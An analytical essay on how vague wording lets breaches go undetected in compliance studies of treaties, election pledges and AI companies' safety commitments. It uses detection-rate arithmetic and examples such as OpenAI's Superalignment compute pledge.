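# Why vague commitments look better kept than they are: undetected breach in compliance studies

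## What a compliance study counts

A compliance study measures how far the parties to a treaty, a law or a public pledge do what its text requires. Political scientists have long studied compliance with international agreements and political parties' election promises, and researchers have recently begun to study the pledges of artificial intelligence companies in the same way. The result is usually the percentage of promises kept. How much that percentage means depends on whether the researchers could have noticed a broken promise, which depends a good deal on how the promise was worded.

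A company might promise to publish a test report on a new product by 1 March and to take appropriate care before releasing it. On 2 March, anyone can check online whether the company has published the report. If it hasn't, it has broken its first promise and would struggle to deny it. People could dispute whether a two-page summary counts as a "test report", but most cases likely to arise have an obvious answer.

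An outsider has little basis for judging whether the second promise was kept. Any care before release happens inside the company, in meetings and test runs that leave few public traces. Even if an outsider obtained every internal record and learned that the company tested the product for three weeks, found two faults and fixed one, engineers might disagree about whether that was appropriate care, and the wording of the promise would not settle the question. Whether the company was careful or careless, the outsider cannot mark the promise as broken unless something flagrant comes to light, such as a release with no testing at all.

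### From a text to a rate

In most compliance studies, researchers split a text into provisions, which are promises or requirements that can each be assessed separately. They then gather evidence on each provision, use a coding rule to turn the evidence into scores, and compute a compliance rate.

How coders split a text into commitments determines what the compliance rate measures. The University of Toronto has scored governments on their G7 summit promises since 1996, and the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) sets out how its coders should split them. For example, a pledge to reduce dependence on imported energy through conservation and through alternative energy sources counts as two commitments, because it contains two measurable instruments. The manual also excludes some language altogether. "Peace" and "prosperity"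 on their own are usually too general to count as commitments, but "growth" counts because economists measure it by gross domestic product.

Researchers who study election promises filter them in much the same way. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016) collected 18,743 pledges from 54 campaigns in 12 countries. They counted a statement as a pledge only if evidence could show whether the party had done what it said, so they excluded a declaration of support for "fair treatment for all" as rhetoric. Their results therefore describe only how well parties keep their testable promises.

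Other researchers include vague provisions. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the US government secured from them, most of them in 2023. The commitments had no decidable criteria for success, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Four indicators came from a single sentence of the seventh commitment, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. A vague provision can affect a study's compliance rate only if researchers keep it when they split the commitments into indicators, as they did with several here.

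The evidence varies with the field. Thomson and colleagues could use legislation, ministerial decrees and budget data, because governments carry out much of what they promise in public. Wang and colleagues used only what the companies themselves had disclosed by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports.

A coding rule is a study's instruction for turning evidence about a provision into a score. The Toronto coders give +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. Thomson and colleagues sorted pledges into fully, partially and not fulfilled. Wang and colleagues gave a 1 if public documents were enough to show that a company had satisfied an indicator, and a 0 otherwise. A coding rule also has to cover undecided cases, in which the evidence or the wording does not allow a coder to mark the provision as kept or broken. Studies differ a great deal in how they score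 these cases.

Researchers usually test a coding rule by having several people apply it separately. In the election study, seven researchers judged the same 40 pledges and agreed, on average, 93 percent of the time. Agreement on what counted as a pledge was lower, at 74 percent among nine coders who read part of one Canadian manifesto. Much of the hard judgement in such a study seems to lie in deciding what counts as a pledge, before any scoring begins. Wang's two coders, who worked without that filtering step, agreed on 363 of their 480 scores (75.6 percent), and the team named ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements. The comparison with the 93 percent is loose, since the election researchers all worked from the same file of evidence and Wang's coders also had to cope with uneven company documentation.

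The last step is to calculate the compliance rate. Governing parties at least partially fulfilled 5,044 of their 8,547 pledges, or 59 percent. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 White House indicators, or 83.3 percent, against an average of 53.3 percent across the companies. Even this step involves choices, since the 59 percent would have been lower if Thomson and colleagues had counted only complete fulfilment.

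### Breach, and the record of it

A breach is conduct that falls short of what a provision requires, whether or not anyone notices. The recorded compliance rate is the share of provisions that a study reports as kept. The true compliance rate is the share actually kept, among provisions worded clearly enough to be either kept or broken. Suppose a company makes ten clear promises and breaks four, but researchers can show only one of the breaches and score the other nine promises as kept. The recorded rate is then 90 percent, while the true rate is 60 percent.

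The proviso about clear text matters for promises like "appropriate care". If well-informed people could still disagree about those three weeks of testing after seeing all the facts, there may be no true answer that the study missed.

Scholars of international law faced these problems long before anyone scored an AI company. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998), a review of research on why states keep treaties, starts from the political scientist Oran Young's definition, under which a violation occurs when behaviour "departs significantly from prescribed behavior". The coder must therefore decide how large a shortfall is significant. Simmons reports that most researchers admit it is hard to judge whether a given policy amounts to compliance. Negotiators often write agreements to permit a range of readings. Governments often act in ways that are deliberately ambiguous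 or slow, under conditions that make checking difficult, and some try in good faith and still fall short. Some researchers respond by judging conduct against the expectations that generally prevail among the parties. Constructivist scholars go further and hold that the analyst should not impose a standard from outside. Two researchers who took these different views could count different numbers of breaches from the same conduct and the same clause.

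Simmons also notes that the denominator of a compliance rate is unclear for a standing rule, such as a duty to refrain from some practice, because nobody has a list of the occasions on which a state might have broken it. Compliance with court rulings is easier to count, since each ruling is a separate and often precise demand. But rulings are probably a biased sample, because the governments that submit to a court are likely to be the ones already willing to make concessions.

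### Precision

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) gives the standard account of precision, as part of a way to describe how law-like an international agreement is. It defines precision as meaning that "rules unambiguously define the conduct they require, authorize, or proscribe". It adds that precision narrows the scope for reasonable interpretation, and treats it as a matter of degree. A precise provision is therefore one whose wording settles in most cases what conduct would satisfy it, while a vague one leaves many cases open to reasonable disagreement.

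Vague law is common and often works well. Abbott and colleagues contrast rules, such as a ban on driving faster than 50 miles per hour, with standards, such as a ban on driving recklessly. The community decides in advance what breaks a rule, but it decides what breaks a standard afterwards, on the facts of the case, and normally leaves that decision to a court. A phrase like "due care" is workable in domestic law because courts have applied it many times, and their precedents make it increasingly exact. Most of international relations has no courts doing this, so the parties whose conduct an imprecise norm should govern usually interpret it themselves. Similarly, a company that promises appropriate care in a press release is largely left to interpret its own promise.

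According to Abbott and colleagues, some treaty language is so vague that no one can meaningfully assess compliance with it. The labour agreement attached to the North American Free Trade Agreement, for instance, requires its parties to "provide for high labor standards". Abbott and colleagues think such wording is generally chosen deliberately, for political reasons, and is seldom a drafting failure.

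A discretionary provision lets the party bound by it judge whether or how it applies. Many arms control treaties allow a state to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. "Extraordinary" is vague, but it matters more that the state itself decides. If the company had promised to take whatever care it judged appropriate, almost the only way it could clearly breach that promise would be to make no judgement at all.

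### Compliance, effectiveness and adequacy

A high compliance rate, even an accurate one, does not show that a rule changed anything. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, defines effectiveness as the difference between what a state does under a law and what it would have done without it. A state can comply with a law that has little or no effect on its behavior. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, measured cuts in greenhouse gas emissions against 1990, before the Soviet economy collapsed, so Russia had already made huge reductions by the time it ratified, for reasons unrelated to the treaty. A human rights treaty may have an effect without full compliance, if governments treat people better because of it but still fall short of its terms.

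A precise rule does not guarantee an effect either. Abbott and colleagues, who credit the example to the legal philosopher Fred Schauer, imagine drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean ten miles per hour below normal. A sign reading "drive slowly" brings them down to 40, while a speed limit of 55 does not change their speed. A researcher with a speed camera would record perfect compliance with the limit but would have no agreed way to score compliance with the sign. This follows from Meyer's definitions, under which measuring compliance requires a concrete notion of what the rule demands, while measuring effectiveness requires only knowing whether conduct changed.

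Adequacy is different again. It means that the rule was worth having. The company's test report could appear on time and contain nothing useful. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed something close to adequacy when they compared the published safety rules of twelve AI companies with 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8 to 34 percent. They measure what the documents contain, not whether the companies followed them, though they look like compliance rates. The company that scored 8 percent might have kept every rule in its document.

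### AI safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues graded safety frameworks, which are AI companies' published rules for testing their most capable models and for the safeguards they will apply. Companies use various names for them, such as "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework". At least 12 companies had published or announced one by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Some laws now require companies to follow their own frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will require the same of large developers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's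 *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the amended law's effective date as January 1, 2027.

Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation of a company's own framework under the Californian law. The statute contains both precise and vague wording. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It must also review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". Outsiders have so far done little to check whether developers follow their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes this partly to the frameworks' newness, scarce public information and the lack of standardised external audits.

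### The argument

The reason for expecting vague commitments to look better kept than they are comes down to three premises and a conclusion drawn from them:

1. Compliance studies record only those breaches that someone can show.
2. Vague wording makes a breach harder to show.
3. Compliance studies count unproven breach as compliance.
4. Therefore compliance studies rate vague provisions too highly relative to precise ones.

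## How a breach can escape the record

A breach can go unrecorded because the conduct is hidden or because the commitment's wording is unsettled. A leak or an inspection can reveal hidden conduct. It helps much less with unsettled wording, because a coder who has all the facts about a company's conduct may still be unable to say what the text required and whether the company broke it.

The premise that vague wording makes a breach harder to show concerns cases where it is unclear what a promise requires. Secrecy can also hide a breach, and it is easy to blame the wording instead. If the company that promised "appropriate care" had promised 500 hours of testing, an outsider would still not know how many hours it had done.

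### Open texture

No drafter can settle every case in advance. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961), in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law*, illustrated this with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, buses and motorcycles, but a child's electric toy car resembles these in only some ways, so whoever applies the rule has to choose whether to include it. Hart called this feature of general rules their open texture. He thought better drafting could reduce it but never remove it, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in the cases they miss. If they banned vehicles to keep the park quiet without thinking of toy cars, they have not yet decided whether quiet matters more than children's play.

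Philosophers call cases like the toy car borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* describes a real one, the English case of Garner v Burr (1951). Parliament had made it an offence to use a vehicle on a road without pneumatic tyres. Lawrence Burr fitted iron wheels to a chicken coop and towed it down the road behind a tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they did not think a chicken coop was a vehicle. The appeal court disagreed, partly because the regulations were meant to protect road surfaces and iron wheels could damage them. The courts reached opposite results even though nobody had hidden anything and the rule was fairly precise, since most things on a road plainly are or are not vehicles.

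A vague provision has many more borderline cases than a precise one. A ban on careless driving, for example, might cover driving on bald tyres, but tyres go bald gradually, and losing one molecule of rubber never seems to make a tyre bald. Lawmakers accept this uncertainty because driving can be careless in too many ways for one measurable test to cover.

Hart pointed out that even very general standards have some indisputable violations. If a law requires a utility to charge a "fair rate", an extortionate price for a vital service breaks it on any reading. Vague provisions usually have some clear breaches like this, along with a wide range of doubtful cases.

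In a 1958 debate with Hart, which *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer 2008) revisits, Lon Fuller objected that the wording of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself. Fuller may have been right, but his objection does little to weaken a compliance study. Coders need to agree on the plain cases, and it matters little whether they agree because of the words alone or also because they share a sense of what the rule is for.

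### What the parties know and what a court can establish

Economists who study contracts call a fact observable if the parties can see it, and verifiable if they could also prove it to a court. A café owner might taste that the baker has switched to cheaper butter. If proving it to a judge would cost more than the bread is worth, the breach is observable but, in practice, not verifiable.

A coder is in a similar position to the judge but cannot summon witnesses or demand documents. The people who receive a public pledge are often no better informed than the coder. Dozens of employees may know that their company has broken its pledge without the public finding out.

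Even inspectors may miss a polluting firm's violation, or find it without getting enough evidence for a penalty, as Heyes (1994) notes in *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous*.

Vague wording adds a step to proving a breach. Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, explain that a party accused of breaking a promise of "reasonable care" would first propose to the court which activities, or "proxies", amount to reasonable care, and then offer evidence of having done them. The parties to a precise contract choose the proxies when they draft it, while the parties to a vague one leave the choice to the court. In a compliance study the coder has to choose them, but that choice binds nobody, so the company can always reply that its own idea of care was different but equally reasonable.

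This makes vague promises harder to check, but not impossible. Vague terms are common in commercial contracts, and enforcing them need not be very expensive, although some contract theorists predicted that businesses would avoid them because courts could not verify performance. But courts usually don't enforce voluntary pledges.

### Four combinations

Precision and visibility can vary separately, which gives four kinds of case.

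| | Visible conduct | Hidden conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **Precise wording** | A company promises to publish a test report by 1 March. Anyone can look for it online on 2 March. | OpenAI promises 20 percent of its secured computing power to one area of research. Outsiders cannot see how it divides up its computers. |
| **Vague wording** | The law bans careless driving. Police measure the tread on a driver's worn tyres, but people disagree about whether driving on them was careless. | A company promises appropriate care before a release. Outsiders cannot see the testing and have no agreed standard for judging it. |

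The missing test report is the easiest breach to record, and a lack of appropriate care is usually the hardest. But the two promises differ in both precision and visibility, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of wording alone. Real pledges may well follow the same pattern. Promises to publish something by a certain date are both precise and visible, while promises to be careful tend to concern what happens inside an organisation. A researcher who compared precise and vague provisions without recording how visible the conduct was could therefore conclude that breaches went undetected because the wording was vague, when in fact the conduct was hidden.

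A breach of a vague rule can also be obvious. A police officer who sees a driver reading a newspaper at the wheel can recognize careless driving without a precise definition of it.

### OpenAI's computing-power pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. "Compute" means computing power, which depends largely on access to specialised chips.

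To check this promise, an outsider would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and how much of it the company then used for the research. Both figures were internal to the company.

The pledge came into question ten months later because insiders talked. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024), an article in Fortune, drew on about six people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never received anything close to 20 percent. It got far less in the company's regular budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and senior staff routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. Leike, who had just resigned, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". By then OpenAI had disbanded the team, which had about 25 members. The company did not respond to Kahn's request for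 comment.

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs, their shares in the company, or both. OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he had not known about the clause and that the company had never enforced it. Even an unenforced clause could keep people quiet, so the shortage might easily have stayed secret.

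The reporting is good evidence that the team got much less compute than people expected, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. One source told Kahn that the company never made clear how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first and most of the total in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost no compute by 2024 without breaking its promise, and the four years do not end until July 2027. OpenAI also had not promised all of the compute to one team. Its announcement described the team as the company's main research bet but said OpenAI expected many other teams to contribute.

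In July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour the commitment and, if not, what percentage it was devoting to safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024), and Altman posted that the 20 percent was for "safety efforts across the entire company". That is broader than the original pledge, which was for superintelligence alignment. OpenAI had described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts on misuse, bias and the safety of current models. If those efforts now count towards the 20 percent, the promise has become easier to keep. NDTV reported no figure for the share spent.

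The pledge was therefore less precise than its percentage suggests, but the percentage still helped. Insiders could say that the team was nowhere near 20 percent, and the senators could ask about a specific number. If OpenAI had promised "substantial computing resources", insiders could have described the same refusals, but the company could have replied that what it gave was substantial. Precision makes a breach easier to detect, but someone still has to see the conduct. A researcher who accepted only companies' own disclosures, as Wang and colleagues did in scoring the White House commitments, would have had to exclude Kahn's article.

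### When the text gives no answer

One serious objection is that none of this counts as hidden breach. If a provision's wording is truly indeterminate, conduct in the doubtful area does not break it, and a study that records no breach there is correct. On this view, a high compliance rate for vague provisions may mean very little, but undetected breach has not inflated it.

How often the objection applies depends partly on what vagueness is. The chapter *Vagueness and the Law* compares two theories. One holds that every vague word has a sharp boundary that people can never locate, and the other that vague words are only partly defined, so in some borderline cases there is no fact of the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises a related dispute in legal philosophy. Ronald Dworkin held that a question of legal rights virtually always has a right answer, while Hart held that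 the law sometimes leaves the question open and gives judges discretion to decide it. If Dworkin's view carries over to pledges, a coder who calls a borderline promise kept may be mistaken, even if nobody can prove it, but if Hart's view carries over, the coder's decision may be neither right nor wrong.

Suppose a company promises to "take appropriate care" before releasing a product, then does no testing at all, though the product could plainly hurt people. The company has broken its promise on any sensible reading of "appropriate care". If outsiders don't find out, a study could count this breach as compliance. Secrecy protects the company here, rather than the vague wording, so a single leaked email could expose the breach.

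Suppose the company does token testing. An engineer tries the product for an afternoon and files a form that nobody reads, and the company truthfully announces that it tested the product before release. Most informed people would probably call this a breach if they knew the details, but a leak showing that the test took one afternoon would not settle whether it was one. The company could say that the product was simple, or that it relied on tests of an earlier version. Critics would have to establish what appropriate care required before they could show that the company fell short. Vague wording does the most to conceal a breach in cases like this, because the breach is fairly clear but proving it takes an extra argument that a cautious coder may not want to make.

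The objection is strongest in the contested case from earlier, where the company fixed one of the two faults it found and engineers with all the records still disagreed about whether that was enough. There may indeed have been no breach to find. If the company had made a precise promise, such as to fix every fault it found before release, leaving one unfixed would clearly have been a breach.

The objection therefore holds for some cases but not for vague provisions in general, because most of them have a core of clear violations that can go undetected. How much this matters depends on how often conduct falls in that core. Hart thought the extreme examples of unfair rates were unlikely to come up in practice, and that the real difficulties lay between them. If AI companies rarely skip testing altogether, a study of their pledges will contain few undetected breaches of the clearest kind, and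 its results will depend more on cases where testing was token or contested.

The objection also does not justify scoring contested cases as kept. If the text does not settle a case, "kept" is as unfounded as "broken". Criminal law sometimes gives the accused the benefit of the doubt about wording, to avoid punishing people for conduct that the law did not clearly forbid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a possible legal requirement to apply vague criminal statutes only in clear cases. A researcher estimating how many promises companies kept has no such reason to favour one answer.

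### Why parties write vaguely

If vague wording makes breach harder to prove, a party that expects to fall short has a reason to prefer it. Thomas's *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language* (2023) recommends a vague term if it would bring a material strategic advantage, or if a precise term would reveal confidential information or send a bad signal. For example, a company that promised to test for twelve named faults would show its competitors and customers which faults worried it.

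Heyes modelled a similar incentive for polluting firms. A firm in the model can spend money on avoiding illegal discharges, or on making its violations harder to prove, which Heyes calls investing in "uninspectability". One way to do this is to buy the land around a plant so that inspectors must use their sensors from further away. The firm chooses its spending on care, e, and on uninspectability, n, to minimise

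e + λn + π(e) × μ × p(t, n) × f

where λ is the price of uninspectability, π(e) is the chance of an illegal discharge, μ is the chance of an inspection, p(t, n) is the chance that an inspection of a violating firm leads to a penalty, and f is the fine. More care lowers π. More thorough inspections, t, raise p, while uninspectability lowers it. Since the last term is the expected fine, the firm can reduce it either by polluting less often or by becoming harder to catch.

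More frequent inspections give the firm more reason both to take care and to make itself hard to inspect. Under some conditions, the firm invests so much in being hard to inspect that it takes less care than before. More thorough inspections do not have this effect, because Heyes assumes that they make this investment less effective.

The model is about factories and does not directly cover drafting. But a company that writes its own pledge or safety framework can make breach harder to prove by choosing looser words, which may cost it much less than land. The main drawback is probably that readers give less credit to a loose promise. If the comparison holds, scoring pledges more often could encourage companies to write vaguer ones, unless the scorers also looked more closely at what companies did.

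There are also innocent reasons for vagueness. Drafters often do not know what the future will require, as Hart emphasised, and an overly specific rule can give bad results in cases they never considered. In his decision tree, Thomas also recommends a vague term, sometimes with precise examples, when a precise one would contain material errors or let the other side get around it. He includes the cost of negotiating precise language as a factor too. Parties who cannot agree on a number may still agree on "appropriate", and a vague compromise may be better than no agreement. An AI company that does not yet know which tests will be useful in two years could promise appropriate testing in good faith. A company that planned to do very little could make the same promise, so wording alone is poor evidence of motive.

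Research on climate pledges separates some of these reasons. Under the Paris Agreement, governments decide for themselves how much to promise. Tørstad and Wiborg (2023), in *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges*, treat a pledge's ambiguity as the sum of strategic ambiguity and structural uncertainty, which arises when a government lacks the information to judge what it can deliver. They argue that uncertain governments promise less because they expect to be punished at home and abroad if they fail. They analyzed all the pledges under the agreement and found that ambiguous pledges were less ambitious than precise ones. Democracies were also more cautious than autocracies, which fits the theory if voters punish broken promises.

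Tørstad and Wiborg connect this caution with higher compliance. A government that makes a vague pledge may have promised little and done what it promised, so some of any gap between the compliance rates of vague and precise pledges could be genuine. Researchers would need to know how demanding each pledge was before they attributed the rest to undetected breach.

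## How undetected breach changes a comparison of compliance rates

If a study finds that parties kept more of their vague promises than of their precise ones, simple arithmetic can help separate the real part of the gap from the part that undetected breach creates. The arithmetic applies to studies that count a provision as kept unless someone has proved a breach. It excludes provisions whose wording doesn't settle whether a party complied.

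Let b be the true breach rate, meaning the share of provisions that the parties actually broke. Let d be the detection rate, the share of those breaches that the study records. The study then records a breach for a share bd of all provisions, so

recorded compliance = 1 − bd

True compliance is 1 − b. The recorded rate is too high by b(1 − d), the share of provisions with an undetected breach. In the earlier example of a company that broke four of its ten promises and was caught once, b was 0.4 and d was 0.25, so the recorded rate was 30 percentage points too high.

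### A worked example

Suppose a study scores 100 precise provisions and 100 vague ones. The parties broke 30 of the precise provisions, and the researchers proved 27 of those breaches. The parties broke 50 of the vague provisions, but the researchers proved only 10 breaches. These figures, like the other invented ones in this section, do not estimate any real detection rate.

| | True breach rate (b) | Detection rate (d) | Recorded compliance | True compliance | Inflation |
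|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Precise provisions** | 0.30 | 0.90 | 73% | 70% | 3 points |
| **Vague provisions** | 0.50 | 0.20 | 90% | 50% | 40 points |

The parties broke their vague promises far more often, but anyone who read only the recorded rates would conclude that they took those promises more seriously.

Using the subscripts p for precise and v for vague, the ranking reverses in this way whenever

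dₚ / dᵥ > bᵥ / bₚ

provided that the parties really did break more of the vague provisions. In the example, researchers were 4.5 times as likely to detect a precise breach as a vague one, while vague breaches were only about 1.7 times as common. To rank the two groups correctly, the researchers would have had to prove more than 27 of the 50 vague breaches.

Poor detection does not reverse a ranking if it is equally poor for both groups. If the researchers had caught half of the breaches in each group, they would have recorded 85 percent compliance for precise provisions and 75 percent for vague ones. The order would be right, but the gap would be half its true size. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) describes the same property in machine learning, where often only some of the positive cases in the data are labeled. If every positive case has the same chance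 of being labeled, the labels still rank groups correctly. The case against vague provisions therefore depends on unequal detection.

Unequal detection may have caused a similar reversal in American hospital statistics. Hospitals' rates of blood clots after surgery are a widely reported measure of their quality. *Evaluation of surveillance bias* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) examined Medicare claims for 954,926 surgical discharges. The hospitals with the most outward signs of quality, such as accreditations, gave preventive treatment slightly more often than those with the fewest, but they recorded more clots, at 6.4 per 1,000 discharges against 4.8. The quarter of hospitals that scanned least for clots did 32 scans per 1,000 discharges and recorded 5.0 clots, while the quarter that scanned most did 167 and recorded 13.5.

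The better hospitals may have found more of their clots. The figures do not prove this, because doctors also order more scans when more patients have symptoms. Symptoms are a weaker explanation where doctors scan on a fixed schedule. In *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a review of studies of brain-injured patients, the clot rate was 5.5 percent where doctors scanned only for a clinical reason and 20.7 percent where they scanned everyone twice a week. The second figure comes from a single group of patients, so differences between the patients could explain some of the gap.

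### Splitting the gap

In the worked example, recorded compliance is 17 points higher for vague provisions than for precise ones. That gap combines a difference in conduct with a difference in detection:

bₚdₚ − bᵥdᵥ = (bₚ − bᵥ)dᵥ + bₚ(dₚ − dᵥ)

The left side is the recorded gap. On the right, (bₚ − bᵥ)dᵥ is the real part, the gap that would remain if precise breaches were as hard to detect as vague ones. The detection part, bₚ(dₚ − dᵥ), is what the precise provisions lose because their breaches are easier to detect. With the figures above,

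−0.04 + 0.21 = 0.17

Conduct alone would have put the vague provisions 4 points behind, but the difference in detection more than made up for it.

True compliance differs by 20 points, but the real part is only 4 points because at a detection rate of 0.20 only a fifth of the difference would be recorded. Using the precise detection rate instead would give −0.18 for the real part and 0.35 for the detection part. The total and the signs are the same under either method, but the sizes differ, so the split is a better guide to the direction of each effect than to its size.

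### When vague promises ask for less

The main rival explanation is that parties actually keep vague commitments more often because those commitments require less of them. In that case, the true breach rate is lower for vague commitments than for precise ones (bᵥ < bₚ), so the real part of the recorded gap is positive and may account for all of it.

*Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy* (Koremenos and Hong, 2012) gives an example from arms control. A state that scrapped one missile would comply with a treaty that said only "reduce ballistic weapons", but would breach one that required a cut of 500 missiles. Under the looser text, there is no breach to hide. The paper also mentions that imprecise wording may let a state pass off real noncompliance as compliance. The same phrase could both permit some conduct that a stricter text would forbid and make it harder to prove that other conduct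 is forbidden.

Political scientists had a similar dispute in the 1990s about treaties in general. Several scholars had found that states mostly kept their treaties with little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement mattered less than people thought. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She counts the mistakes at their concerts, finds few, and decides that rehearsals do not matter. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

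Downs and colleagues also explain why demanding treaties should be harder to keep. In their model of two countries with high tariffs, deeper required cuts raise the temptation to cheat faster than they raise the treaty's benefits. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent survives if each side would punish cheating for two periods, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. *Information and International Agreements* (2010) argues that governments unsure of the costs often negotiate "shallow" treaties, which commit them to little more than they would do anyway, and that this keeps violations rare.

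These arguments are about how much a treaty requires, which is different from how vague it is. The 55-mile speed limit in the earlier example was precise but required nothing of the drivers. The vague phrase "appropriate care" could require a great deal of a company whose product might kill people. Vagueness and low demands do seem to go together in climate pledges, where Tørstad and Wiborg found that ambiguous pledges were less ambitious, so the rival explanation is plausible for at least some vague provisions.

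Subject matter also complicates the comparison. Koremenos and Hong studied a random sample of 234 international agreements and rated 39 percent of the human rights agreements as somewhat or very vague, compared with 2 percent of the economic ones. Uncertainty about what other parties were doing was a serious problem in 46 percent of the human rights agreements and 2 percent of the economic ones. For instance, it is hard to know from abroad how guards treat prisoners. A study that compared vague treaties with precise ones would largely be comparing human rights agreements with economic ones, and would probably find unequal detection even if wording had no effect on detection. But Koremenos and Hong also report that vaguer agreements more often give an international body the power to settle disputes, which could make their breaches easier to establish. Companies' voluntary pledges usually have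 no such body.

### Why the record cannot settle it

Recorded rates alone cannot show which of these explanations is right, because they contain only the product bd, the true breach rate multiplied by the share of breaches detected. A recorded breach rate of 10 percent fits a true rate of 10 percent if researchers catch every breach, 20 percent if they catch half, and 50 percent if they catch a fifth. The table applies these possibilities to the vague provisions in the example and leaves the precise provisions unchanged. The recorded gap is 17 points in every row.

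| Detection rate, vague provisions | True breach rate, vague provisions | True compliance, vague provisions | Real part of gap | Detection part of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 90% | +0.20 | −0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 80% | +0.05 | +0.12 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 50% | −0.04 | +0.21 |

In the top row, the rival explanation is entirely right. In the middle row, the parties did keep a larger share of their vague promises than of their precise ones, but most of the gap comes from detection. In the bottom row, they kept a smaller share. At a detection rate of one third, the parties would have broken 30 percent of their vague promises, the same share as of their precise ones. Whether the vague promises were better kept therefore depends on whether researchers would catch more or less than one vague breach in three, and the recorded rates provide no evidence about that.

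Bekker and Davis use medical records, which list the diseases doctors have diagnosed, to explain the same problem. A patient without a diabetes diagnosis may be healthy or may never have seen a doctor. If few patients have the diagnosis, the disease may be rare or doctors may be missing it, and we can't tell which from the records alone. Bekker and Davis call treating every unlabelled case as negative the "most naive" assumption, but add that people often make it because it lets them use standard methods. A study that counts unproven breach as compliance makes the same assumption.

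Scoring more provisions would not help either. A study of 10,000 vague provisions could measure a recorded breach rate of 10 percent very precisely, but the true rate could still be 10 or 50 percent. If every recorded breach is real, the true breach rate is at least 10 percent, so true compliance is at most 90 percent. To narrow the range further, researchers need outside information about detection, which people in some other fields have obtained by statistical methods.

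The recorded breaches may also be unrepresentative of all breaches. Bekker and Davis note that diseases with fewer symptoms are harder to diagnose. Similarly, a company that did token testing is harder to catch than one that did none. Suppose that 10 of the 50 vague breaches were flagrant and researchers proved 8 of them, while the other 40 were marginal and researchers proved 2. The overall detection rate would still be 0.20, but anyone who read the proven cases would think most breaches of vague provisions were flagrant, when four in five were marginal.

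*Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* (Buechel and Muehlheusser 2016) models a version of this problem in which an authority sees how many offenders its inspector catches, but not how hard the inspector looked or how many people offended. The authority might be a company's headquarters that hears of few violations of its safety code in one division. In the paper's simplest example, a share 1 − p of the population offends when the chance of detection is p, so the inspector catches a share p(1 − p) of the population. If the inspector catches one offender in five, 80 people in 100 offend and 16 get caught. If the inspector catches four in five, only 20 offend, and again 16 get caught. Headquarters would receive the same report whether 80% or 20% of the division broke the rules.

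The report would not show how diligent the inspector was either. Buechel and Muehlheusser point out that an inspector paid only by the number of catches would choose the lax option, because it brings the same pay for less work.

### False findings

The comparison so far has assumed that every recorded breach is real, but researchers and critics also make the opposite mistake of marking a kept promise as broken. Someone who in 2024 scored OpenAI's computing-power pledge as broken might have made this mistake, because the pledge's four-year period ran until 2027.

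Let f be the rate of false findings, the share of kept provisions that a study records as broken. The recorded breach rate, r, now includes both real breaches and false findings:

r = bd + (1 − b)f

Solving for the true breach rate gives

b = (r − f) / (d − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have a disease, and worked out how to correct it.

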